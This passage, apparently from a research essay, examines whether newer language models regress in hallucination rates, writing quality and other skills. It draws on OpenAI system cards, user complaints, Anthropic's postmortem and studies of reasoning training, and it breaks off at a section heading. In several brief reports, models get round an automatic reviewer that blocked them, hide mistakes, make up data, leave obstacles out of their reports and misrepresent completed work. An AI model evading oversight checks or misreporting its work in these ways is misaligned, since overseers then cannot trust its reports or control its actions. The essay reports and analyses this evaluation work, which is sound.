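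The standard does not cover how the tester chose the questions, so a test made entirely of one model's failures could pass. The judge check detects unstable verdicts but not a consistent preference for one model's style. To support a claim that newer models write worse, testers would also need to choose the prompts before anyone had seen either model's output and have blind readers score a sample of the stories.

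## Reports on released models from developers and users

Few public claims about newer models meet that standard. Most rest on the results that developers publish with each release, or on what users notice in daily use. Unlike outside testers, developers have every checkpoint and usage records, and users come across faults that nobody thought to test for. But developers often change their tests, and users can rarely go back to the old model to check.

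### How OpenAI changed its hallucination tests

In 2025, OpenAI's hallucination figures came largely from PersonQA, which it keeps private, and SimpleQA, which is public. On these tests, o3 appeared to do worse than o1. By July 2026, OpenAI had replaced both tests in the hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card with one it built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error.

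| OpenAI report | Questions | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | PersonQA, SimpleQA | Right and wrong answers |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA, two public long-answer tests, ChatGPT conversations | Right and wrong answers; wrong claims; responses with an error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged conversations | Responses with any error; flagged error repeated |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | Wrong claims; responses with any error |
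| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Responses with any error; flagged error repeated |

For each flagged conversation, OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. A drop in repeated errors is easier to achieve, because even an unchanged model won't make the same mistake every time.

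The new test is more realistic. Few people ask ChatGPT for a string of isolated facts about a stranger, which is what PersonQA tests. Flagged conversations have the vague wording and long exchanges of ordinary use, and each includes an apparent error that bothered someone enough to report it.

Error rates on user-flagged conversations are also much harder to compare with other results, because outsiders can run SimpleQA on any model but can't obtain the flagged conversations. SimpleQA marks each question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which showed that o3 attempted more questions than o1. The new measures don't record how much a model leaves unanswered, so a model could lower its error rate by saying less. Users also flag only the errors they notice. If newer models invent more convincing references, for example, a collection of errors that users caught in older models will tend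 to miss them.

A month later, OpenAI broadened the test in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT. It used typical fact-heavy conversations, flagged failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions, with a grading model that had web access to look for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

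GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer" errors in July and about 60% fewer in August. Both results can be true because the August model was a new version with the same name and was compared with a different older model. The July version stayed in use in OpenAI's coding and work products. OpenAI probably also used a lower reasoning setting in August, as it did for the August card's safety tests.

Such results can be combined across generations only if the conversations, the grader and the version of the shared model were the same in each comparison. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects companies' claims, lists OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations. Combined with the August result, that would mean about 75% fewer over two generations (1 − 0.627 × 0.4). However, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant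 in May and June, so the two comparisons may have used different versions. Such updates can change a model's behavior substantially. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI rated 83.9% of the original version's replies as acceptable, and 96.7% of the June version's.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went back to testing only on the flagged conversations. It reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI used the same test in two October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the series has at least some continuity.

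### Warnings, corrections and baselines

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders, datasets and other details change. The warning accompanies a set of safety tests, but the reasons apply equally to hallucination tests. Even within one table, an older model's figures may come from a later version than the one people used at launch, as happened with o3's SimpleQA scores.

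For example, one test in the same card measures how often a coding model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts in the original card, but in 7.3% in an appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September after slightly updating the test. Comparing the two figures would suggest an increase of nearly half, although OpenAI reports no change in the model.

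On the same day, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The change log includes neither the old scores nor a description of the misconfiguration. Because HealthBench is public, an outsider could in principle have caught the mistake by rerunning the test, but nobody outside OpenAI could catch a similar mistake in the flagged conversations.

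The choice of baseline matters too. According to AIgazine, a news site, OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations gave these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. The site's headline improvement of 30 to 40% fits the comparison with GPT-5.1, the weaker of the two earlier models. GPT-5.1 seems to have been a real but temporary regression. Its longer answers gave it more room for error, but its rate of incorrect claims also rose, which length alone wouldn't cause.

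### What developers can see and what they publish

OpenAI's most useful comparison relies on data that only a developer has. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rewrite the last reply, and used a model to label faults in both sets of replies. Because both models answer under the same artificial conditions, many of the errors from the simulation should cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often.

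OpenAI also mentions increases in fabricated facts, which it plays down because they remain very rare and its labelling model is less precise at spotting them. This suggests that fabrication rose in ordinary conversations while errors fell slightly in flagged ones. Both can be true, since the flagged conversations concentrate on cases where older models failed. Neither result is very firm, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many faults at once. Ten comparisons with no real change would produce about one false alarm.

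Developers can also monitor live use, which covers more real questions than any outside benchmark. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71%. But the users, their questions and the length of the answers may also have changed over the period, so the drop may not come entirely from a better model.

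Live data can also contradict a test. In the August card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in the simulated self-harm conversations, with acceptable replies falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. But when the company tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. The live result may well be better evidence, but outsiders cannot verify it.

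OpenAI does publish unfavorable results. Its addendum on sensitive conversations compared SimpleQA results for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, which shared a product name. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the error rate rose from 49% to 52%. If both are shares of all questions, attempts rose by only about one point, so extra guessing explains much less of this change than it might of o3's. With about four thousand questions, a three-point rise in errors is also unlikely to be due to chance, which makes this fairly convincing evidence of a small regression.

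In September 2026, *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that card, lists two declines that OpenAI put among its opening points. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) also fell, and OpenAI had to adjust how they refuse high-risk requests as a result.

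These admissions are strong evidence that OpenAI does not hide every decline. But a company can report each test honestly and still give a favourable picture by choosing which tests to report. A further fall in SimpleQA accuracy would not appear in the July and September cards, because their hallucination sections no longer include SimpleQA.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, says that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's leave out. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 separated right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty on factual questions, and tested false premises separately. Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone can repeat Google's test, unlike tests on the flagged conversations, but only Anthropic's three-way split would show whether a model has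 started to guess more.

### The complaints of 2026

Friedman's claim that models write worse is one of several kinds of complaint. Unusually, Sam Altman agreed with users who disliked GPT-5.2's prose, and he said in January 2026 that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, an older model known for its prose. A chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in a current product, so Altman's admission is good evidence that OpenAI also saw a problem, though it doesn't show how large the decline was.

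Most complaints about GPT-6.2 in November were about how the models carried out tasks rather than their prose. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) describes early testers who found that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to follow. In one case, days of attempted improvements to a coding project reportedly left it performing worse. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

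*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, collected some of the harshest verdicts on GPT-6.2. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd, and said it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no clear progress. That last point is weaker than a claim of regression, since the model may be just as good as the one before. GPT-6.2 Astra had meanwhile come second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking.

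Shumer posted his verdict eight minutes after the launch, so he must have based it on a version he had used earlier. According to Keverenge, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before release, and that some reviewers had missed them. Sottiaux has an interest in discounting bad reviews, but the timing of Shumer's post makes the reply plausible in at least this case. Sottiaux also conceded that creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

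One of the testers' complaints, that the model abandoned tasks without properly explaining why, fairly closely matches OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI found that the model left known obstacles out of its reports, which would give users that impression. The testers and OpenAI may have seen different faults, but the match makes the complaint harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

The number of complaints is much weaker evidence of a regression. If a model makes errors half as often per use as its predecessor but people use it three times as much, they will run into 50% more errors in total. A launch also draws attention to faults that people might have ignored a month earlier.

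### Worse writing or more exposure

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has suggested another explanation for the complaints about style. People who read a lot of AI text may come to find its habits grating even if those habits haven't changed.

A model can seem to grow more formulaic without changing at all if a user gradually reads more of its replies. If the model uses a certain turn of phrase in one reply out of 20, someone who reads two replies a week will see it about five times a year and may never notice, while someone who reads 50 a day will see it more than 900 times a year.

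But exposure can't explain why a coding project runs more slowly or why a model gets facts wrong. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* describes a Reddit user who complained in 2025 about badly wrong figures for countries' economic output and linked to the conversation. Anyone could check those figures. The conversation showed that the model had erred, but not that an older one would have done better. Exposure is also a weak explanation for complaints that begin within days of trying a new model, unless the new model has kept the old one's habits.

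A researcher could test the idea directly by giving two versions the same prompts and counting how often each phrase appears per 100,000 words. Counting per reply would be misleading because the count would rise whenever replies got longer. The rates should be about the same in both versions if exposure is the whole explanation, and some should be higher in the new model if it is more formulaic.

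Such a count needs a lot of text. If a phrase appears 30 times in 100,000 words from the old model and 45 times in 100,000 words from the new one, the 50% rise is only about 1.7 standard errors. With ten times as much text and the same rates, it would be more than five. The uncertainty is larger if the uses cluster in a few replies.

The choice of phrases matters even more. If critics list the phrases that annoy them in the newest model, that model will almost certainly use those phrases more than its predecessor did. The predecessor overused other phrases, which people may have forgotten. A fair list would include the phrases that either model uses much more often than human writers do.

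Other habits are also easy to count, and some have changed. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer on average than GPT-5's, so users who found GPT-5.1 long-winded on medical questions were noticing a real difference. OpenAI also tracks a habit it calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI says that this first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking and that it found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exposure can't explain why this habit appeared in one version and was gone a few versions later.

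### Right about the fault, wrong about the cause

Users can correctly notice that quality has fallen but misjudge the cause. In August 2025, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and some suspected the company of weakening them to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the problems to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how the software chose the next token.

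The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. This made the complaints look inconsistent, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem.

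This is probably the best case for taking complaints seriously, since users noticed a real fault before the developer's tests did. It is also a reason not to treat complaints as evidence about training. The models hadn't changed, so nobody could have learned about the effects of RLVR from those weeks of worse answers.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. Many people who already suspected that OpenAI had quietly made GPT-4 worse took the results as proof, but that interpretation was disputed.

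Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that the tests had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, the March version usually called those prime too, while the June version usually said that numbers were not prime. On a test containing only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. In the coding test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as returned. The test didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

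When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to. That fits a change in default behaviour better than a loss of arithmetic knowledge. The change was still a practical loss for anyone whose prompts or software had worked in March, as Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out.

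### How complaints could become evidence

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could run their comparison, and others could challenge it, because OpenAI had kept dated versions of GPT-4 available to developers. Ordinary users seldom have that option. OpenAI's August 2026 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, so a person who thought the old model wrote better couldn't give both models the same request. Comparing from memory is unreliable, especially because people tend to remember an old model's best answers.

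Developers could fix much of this by archiving each released version under a fixed name, along with its default instructions and settings. They would also need to archive the surrounding software, or at least a record of it, because the saved model alone would not reveal a fault like Anthropic's. Users who complain could help by keeping the full conversation, the date and the model's name.

The next step is a blind comparison. Volunteers would supply real requests, chosen before they saw the new model's answers, and both versions would answer each one several times. The volunteers would then judge pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Some pairs should secretly come from the same model. If volunteers call one answer clearly worse in 30% of those pairs, then 40% for pairs from different models is much weaker evidence of a regression than it would seem on its own.

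The same study could test roon's explanation by recruiting heavy users and people who have read little AI text. If only the heavy users dislike the new model's style, and they dislike the old model's just as much when they read it again, exposure is the likely cause. If both groups prefer the old model, the writing has probably gotten worse.

OpenAI's simulation method can include long conversations, which a set of single prompts leaves out. But GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies in the ChatGPT conversations, so the new model had to continue in another model's style. OpenAI reduced this problem in its coding comparison by using work from both GPT-5.5 and a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Volunteers could similarly donate conversations with each model, and researchers could then check whether the verdict depends on which model started the conversation.

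## Matched comparisons before and after reasoning training

Open models allow a stronger test of what causes a regression than complaints or launch reports about commercial models. Some developers publish the checkpoint from each stage of training, so anyone can give the earlier and later versions the same questions under the same conditions. Researchers can also train copies of one base model in different ways, which comes closest to a true experiment because they control what differs between the copies.

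### What has to stay the same

The later model should have been trained from the earlier one, but many published pairs don't meet this condition. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are often compared, though Zeng and colleagues note that R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used V3 as a stand-in for the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because running the base model would have taken too much computing power. A difference between V3 and R1 could therefore come from V3's own post-training, which may, for example, have taught V3 to decline questions.

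The prompt format matters because a tester has to show a base model what an answer looks like. Yao and colleagues put the same three worked examples in the prompts for base and chat models.

Answer length is harder to match. In maths tests by Tu and colleagues, a small distilled reasoning model typically wrote about 11,000 tokens per problem, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size wrote about 800. A length limit that never affects the older model can cut off the newer one before it answers. Thinking at length also changes the answers, even when the weights stay the same. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that the calibration of Qwen3 models differed substantially between their thinking and non-thinking modes. If only the newer model thinks before answering, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking.

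The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model scores higher. Karouzos and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3 on HumanEval, a coding test. With one attempt per problem, the reasoning version solved 87.7% and the instruction-tuned version 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the instruction-tuned version led 98.2% to 95.7%.

### Two studies with opposite findings

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared six pairs of models with and without reasoning training on three tests. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and for HalluQA, the hallucination rate was the share of answers that a grading model judged untruthful. For HaluEval, the tested model had to pick the correct answer from two candidates, and the rate was the share of wrong picks. Li and Ng report that reasoning models had much higher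 rates across the three tests, and they blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

Most of Li and Ng's pairs can't support that explanation. In four of the six, the reasoning model was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces and had no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek built one of these, a seven-billion-parameter model, from the specialist math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Li and Ng compared it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

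Li and Ng also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward answers a question correctly with probability *p*. Under their simplifying assumptions, the variance of the training signal divided by the square of its mean is (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 1% this is 99, so the model nearly always learns nothing and occasionally gets a large update. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. This is a good explanation of why training might be unstable or leave an existing error in place, but it doesn't explain why training would add errors that the model did not make before.

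Yao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They grouped reasoning models by training method and compared their accuracy with that of earlier or non-reasoning versions on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the larger, easier TriviaQA. The table gives some of their results, in percentages.

| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
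| Imitation, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Base model | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Base model | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Base model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

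All four models trained with the full pipeline improved on both tests. All three RL-only models and all five imitation-only models had a lower average across the two tests.

Some of the RL-only losses came from models that failed to deliver an answer. Yao and colleagues found reasoning that repeated itself, sometimes until the model ran out of space, and final answers that contradicted the reasoning before them. For DeepMath-Zero, an RL-only model whose TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4%, repetition appeared in 14.7% of wrong answers and contradiction in 4.3%. Together, these faults affected at most about 12.5% of all questions, so even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, they would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

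The choice of baselines also favours the full pipeline. Yao and colleagues compared the partly trained models with their base models, but they compared three of the four full-pipeline models with an instruction-tuned model or a non-thinking mode. For Qwen3-32B, they switched thinking off in the same model, so that comparison measures the effect of thinking rather than training. They acknowledge that they trained no models themselves and that firmer conclusions would need stricter controls.

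They also trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and concluded that partial training destroys this information. That result deserves little weight because the table of classifier accuracies is probably a mistake. Nine of the ten accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5%, far worse than tossing a coin.

### Why the findings differ

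Both studies include DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more than V3, while Yao and colleagues found that it recalled more facts. Distillation and model size can't explain a disagreement about the same two models, so the most likely cause is the choice of tests. A model could recall more obscure facts and still repeat popular misconceptions more often, or be worse at choosing between two plausible answers.

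The studies also define hallucination differently. Yao and colleagues use accuracy alone, so a model that starts to guess can only appear to hallucinate less. By that measure, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated less than o1, although its error rate on PersonQA was double o1's. Tu and colleagues provide a better comparison, using Zeng and colleagues' results on SimpleQA and FreshQA. Accuracy and calibration error (ECE) in the table cover only questions that all the compared models of a given size attempted.

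| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy, shared questions | ECE, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, imitation | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| DeepCoder-14B, imitation then RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, imitation | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Skywork-32B, imitation then RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
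| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full pipeline | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Both models attempted all of these questions, so R1's seven-point gain can't come from attempting more. If anything, the shared questions favour V3, because they exclude the ones it skipped. R1 therefore seems to have been more accurate than V3 as well as better calibrated.

The smaller models show no such gain. At 14 billion parameters, the imitation model was two points less accurate than the instruction-tuned one, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, and its calibration was clearly worse. At 32 billion, accuracy was about the same and calibration was somewhat worse.

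DeepCoder and Skywork are especially informative because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the two imitation models above them in the table. This step barely changed the number of unanswered questions, lowered accuracy by about half a point and slightly improved calibration. The large drop in abstention had already happened by the end of the earlier training to imitate reasoning traces. Researchers who compared only the instruction-tuned model with the final one could easily have attributed this drop to RLVR.

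DeepCoder and Skywork both went through imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but neither was more accurate on the shared questions than the instruction-tuned model, so the full pipeline doesn't guarantee the gain that Yao and colleagues' result might suggest. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference either. GLM-4-Z1-9B, a small full-pipeline model, improved in Yao and colleagues' tests, though they compared it with an instruction-tuned model and not its actual starting point. One possible explanation is that the companies behind R1 and GLM used broader training data than the outside teams that trained DeepCoder on code and Skywork on mathematics.

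The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to have declined or improved. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored almost the same on SimpleQA in two studies, 7.4% in Yao and colleagues' test and 7.3% in Zeng and colleagues'. Yao and colleagues found a decline from the base model's 9.7%, while Zeng and colleagues found an improvement over the instruction-tuned model's 5.3%. The instruction-tuned model's low score partly reflects how often it abstained. On the questions that all of Zeng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the change was close to zero. The base model is the true starting point for the training, but the instruction-tuned model is what people would otherwise have used.

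Calibration followed a similar pattern to accuracy. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, an imitation-only model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, however, found reasoning models better calibrated on knowledge questions, even in cases where they were less accurate. It attributes this mainly to slow thinking, partly because ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to think slowly.

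### Training copies on the same questions

Released models differ in too many ways to show which kind of training causes a loss. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics questions. Some copies learned to imitate solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote either with or without its thinking mode. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. Another copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

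| Test | Base model | Imitation, with thinking | Imitation, without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

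Reinforcement learning and imitation with thinking gave similar gains in mathematics, but imitation lowered all four of the other scores while reinforcement learning raised them. The mathematics gain therefore did not require losses in these other skills, and reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail answers did not cause the losses.

Some of what Huan and colleagues call forgetting may be a failure to answer in a form the scoring program could read. In the version of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, a model choosing at random would be right half the time. If Huan and colleagues used a similar version, ignorance alone can't explain a score of 2.3%, and the base model's score of 35.7% is also below chance. The IFEval loss is more likely to reflect a real loss of skill, because IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form.

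Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 released reasoning models, using a "transferability index" that divides the average proportional gain outside mathematics by the average proportional gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently scored higher. But the index can mislead. In the experiment, imitation without thinking scored −250 and imitation with thinking scored −41, even though imitation without thinking kept the higher average on the four non-mathematical tests (29.0 against 21.1). Its index was worse because its gain in mathematics, the divisor, was so small.

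Their explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from another model's text. Their measurements of internal activity fit this for mathematics, where the average shift was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation with thinking. On the non-mathematical tests, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the scores differed widely. Yao and colleagues likewise found that the models whose weights had changed the most were not the ones that lost the most factual accuracy.

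Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model therefore looks harmful in Yao and colleagues' study and helpful in Huan and colleagues'. Different tests could explain this, because Huan and colleagues didn't include one like SimpleQA. The training recipes also differed, and Yao and colleagues' three RL-only models came from three separate projects. The name of a training method evidently isn't enough to predict how it will affect other skills.

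In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found a loss from reinforcement learning itself, this time in a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems, and its score on LISA, a test of outlining the right part of an image, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. The model's perception dropped below its starting level after about 100 training steps, so a shorter run might have missed the decline. But seven of the nine scores they report rose, including those on two general tests, VizWiz (from 50.8 to 62.5) and MMBench (from 71.8 to 77.8). This is good evidence that RLVR can damage a particular skill, but not that it reduces general ability.

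Phan and colleagues also made forgetting more likely by turning off the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which they did to measure the effect of their own remedy separately. Their results also show signs of format problems. Vision-R1-7B, a released reasoning model, scored 0.00 on AI2D, a test about diagrams, while related models scored between 60 and 80. A model that can interpret images wouldn't get every question wrong unless there was a fault in how it answered or how the scoring program read its answers. Format problems can also exaggerate gains. A smaller starting model scored 6.2 on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, and about 65 after reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but much of that gain probably came from learning to give its answer in the right form.

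### How much variety stories lose at each stage

For creative work, the best evidence comes from Olmo's published checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues had each 7-billion-parameter checkpoint write 16 stories per prompt. The table gives the average distance in meaning between the stories.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After imitation | 0.240 | 0.276 |
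| After preference training | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After RLVR | 0.199 | 0.202 |

About 98% of the reasoning version's total drop in score, and 93% of the instruction-tuned version's, came before RLVR. Imitation alone accounted for 88% of the drop in the reasoning version and 78% in the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version started from the reasoning version's imitation checkpoint, and further imitation of text from more varied sources raised its score from 0.240 to 0.276. This suggests the range of training examples matters, as well as the method.

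RLVR came last, when the stories had little variety left to lose, so these shares could understate the harm it would do on its own. Karouzos and colleagues checked this with models that Olmo's developers had made by applying RLVR directly to the base model. These models scored between 0.523 and 0.546, almost the same as the base model. However, this training may have preserved variety partly because it changed so little. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the base model got 56% right in a single attempt and these models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the full reasoning version. An AI judge also found their stories no better than the base model's. To show that RLVR does not reduce variety, researchers would need to test a model that had gained a lot from it.

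When Karouzos and colleagues made the final reasoning model skip its thinking, variety rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, so thinking before writing was not the main cause of the narrowing. They ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The higher setting would probably have made the base model's stories more varied and the measured loss larger.

Some of this loss may only reflect fewer bad stories. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that under 10% of the narrowing on HumanEval and 83% on IFEval remained when they compared only correct answers. Stories have no correct answers, so the same measurement can't be made for them.

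In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for flatness within each story, using larger Olmo models. They took 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, cut them off at various points and had four 32-billion-parameter checkpoints continue them. One measure was how evenly the subject shifts from sentence to sentence. Human writers tend to stay on one thing for a while and then jump, while in a flat story the subject shifts by the same amount each time. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations were 8% more even than the human originals. The gap grew to 15% after imitation and about 22% after preference training, and RLVR changed it little or not at all. The models also wrote fewer sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict and more neutral ones, and their style varied less from story to story.

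The comparison between the base model and the imitation model is the least certain. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints received it inside a chat prompt with an instruction to continue, and this difference in format could have caused some of the flattening. The base model may also have seen some of the *New Yorker* stories in training, which would make its continuations look more human. Both problems are smaller in the comparison between imitation and preference training, which still shows a loss.

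Unevenness also doesn't measure quality. Human stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, scored slightly higher on unevenness than those from *The New Yorker* (0.110 against 0.105). Li and colleagues show that post-training changed how the stories move, but readers would have to judge whether it made them worse.

### From open models to frontier models

Most of these models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The largest, R1, dates from early 2025, and it improved on several measures where smaller models declined. Frontier models could therefore lose less than these experiments suggest, but the difference between R1 and the small models may come from its training rather than its size.

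Other companies may also balance the training stages differently. Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning version imitated about 2.3 million examples and then used about 105,000 prompts for RLVR. Relying much more on RLVR could cause losses that Olmo's checkpoints don't show, particularly if losses grow with longer training, as they did for Phan and colleagues. However, companies can reward many skills at once, which may limit these losses. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was trained with several kinds of reward and stayed close to its starting model on the perception tests where other reasoning models declined. Its developer hasn't disclosed how it balanced the rewards, and frontier companies seldom disclose how they balance their own.

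The fall in abstention, at least, doesn't appear in all of OpenAI's models. Zeng and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's own tests, o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. Since o3 was also trained with reinforcement learning but declined far fewer, some other part of the training must have changed how often the models guessed.

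## Repair experiments and the test of inherent against transitional

Matched comparisons show what certain training recipes did to a model, but not whether another recipe could have given the same reasoning ability without the loss. Repair experiments test this by changing the training, the prompt or the finished model to try to restore the lost skill while keeping the reasoning ability.

### The trade-off limit

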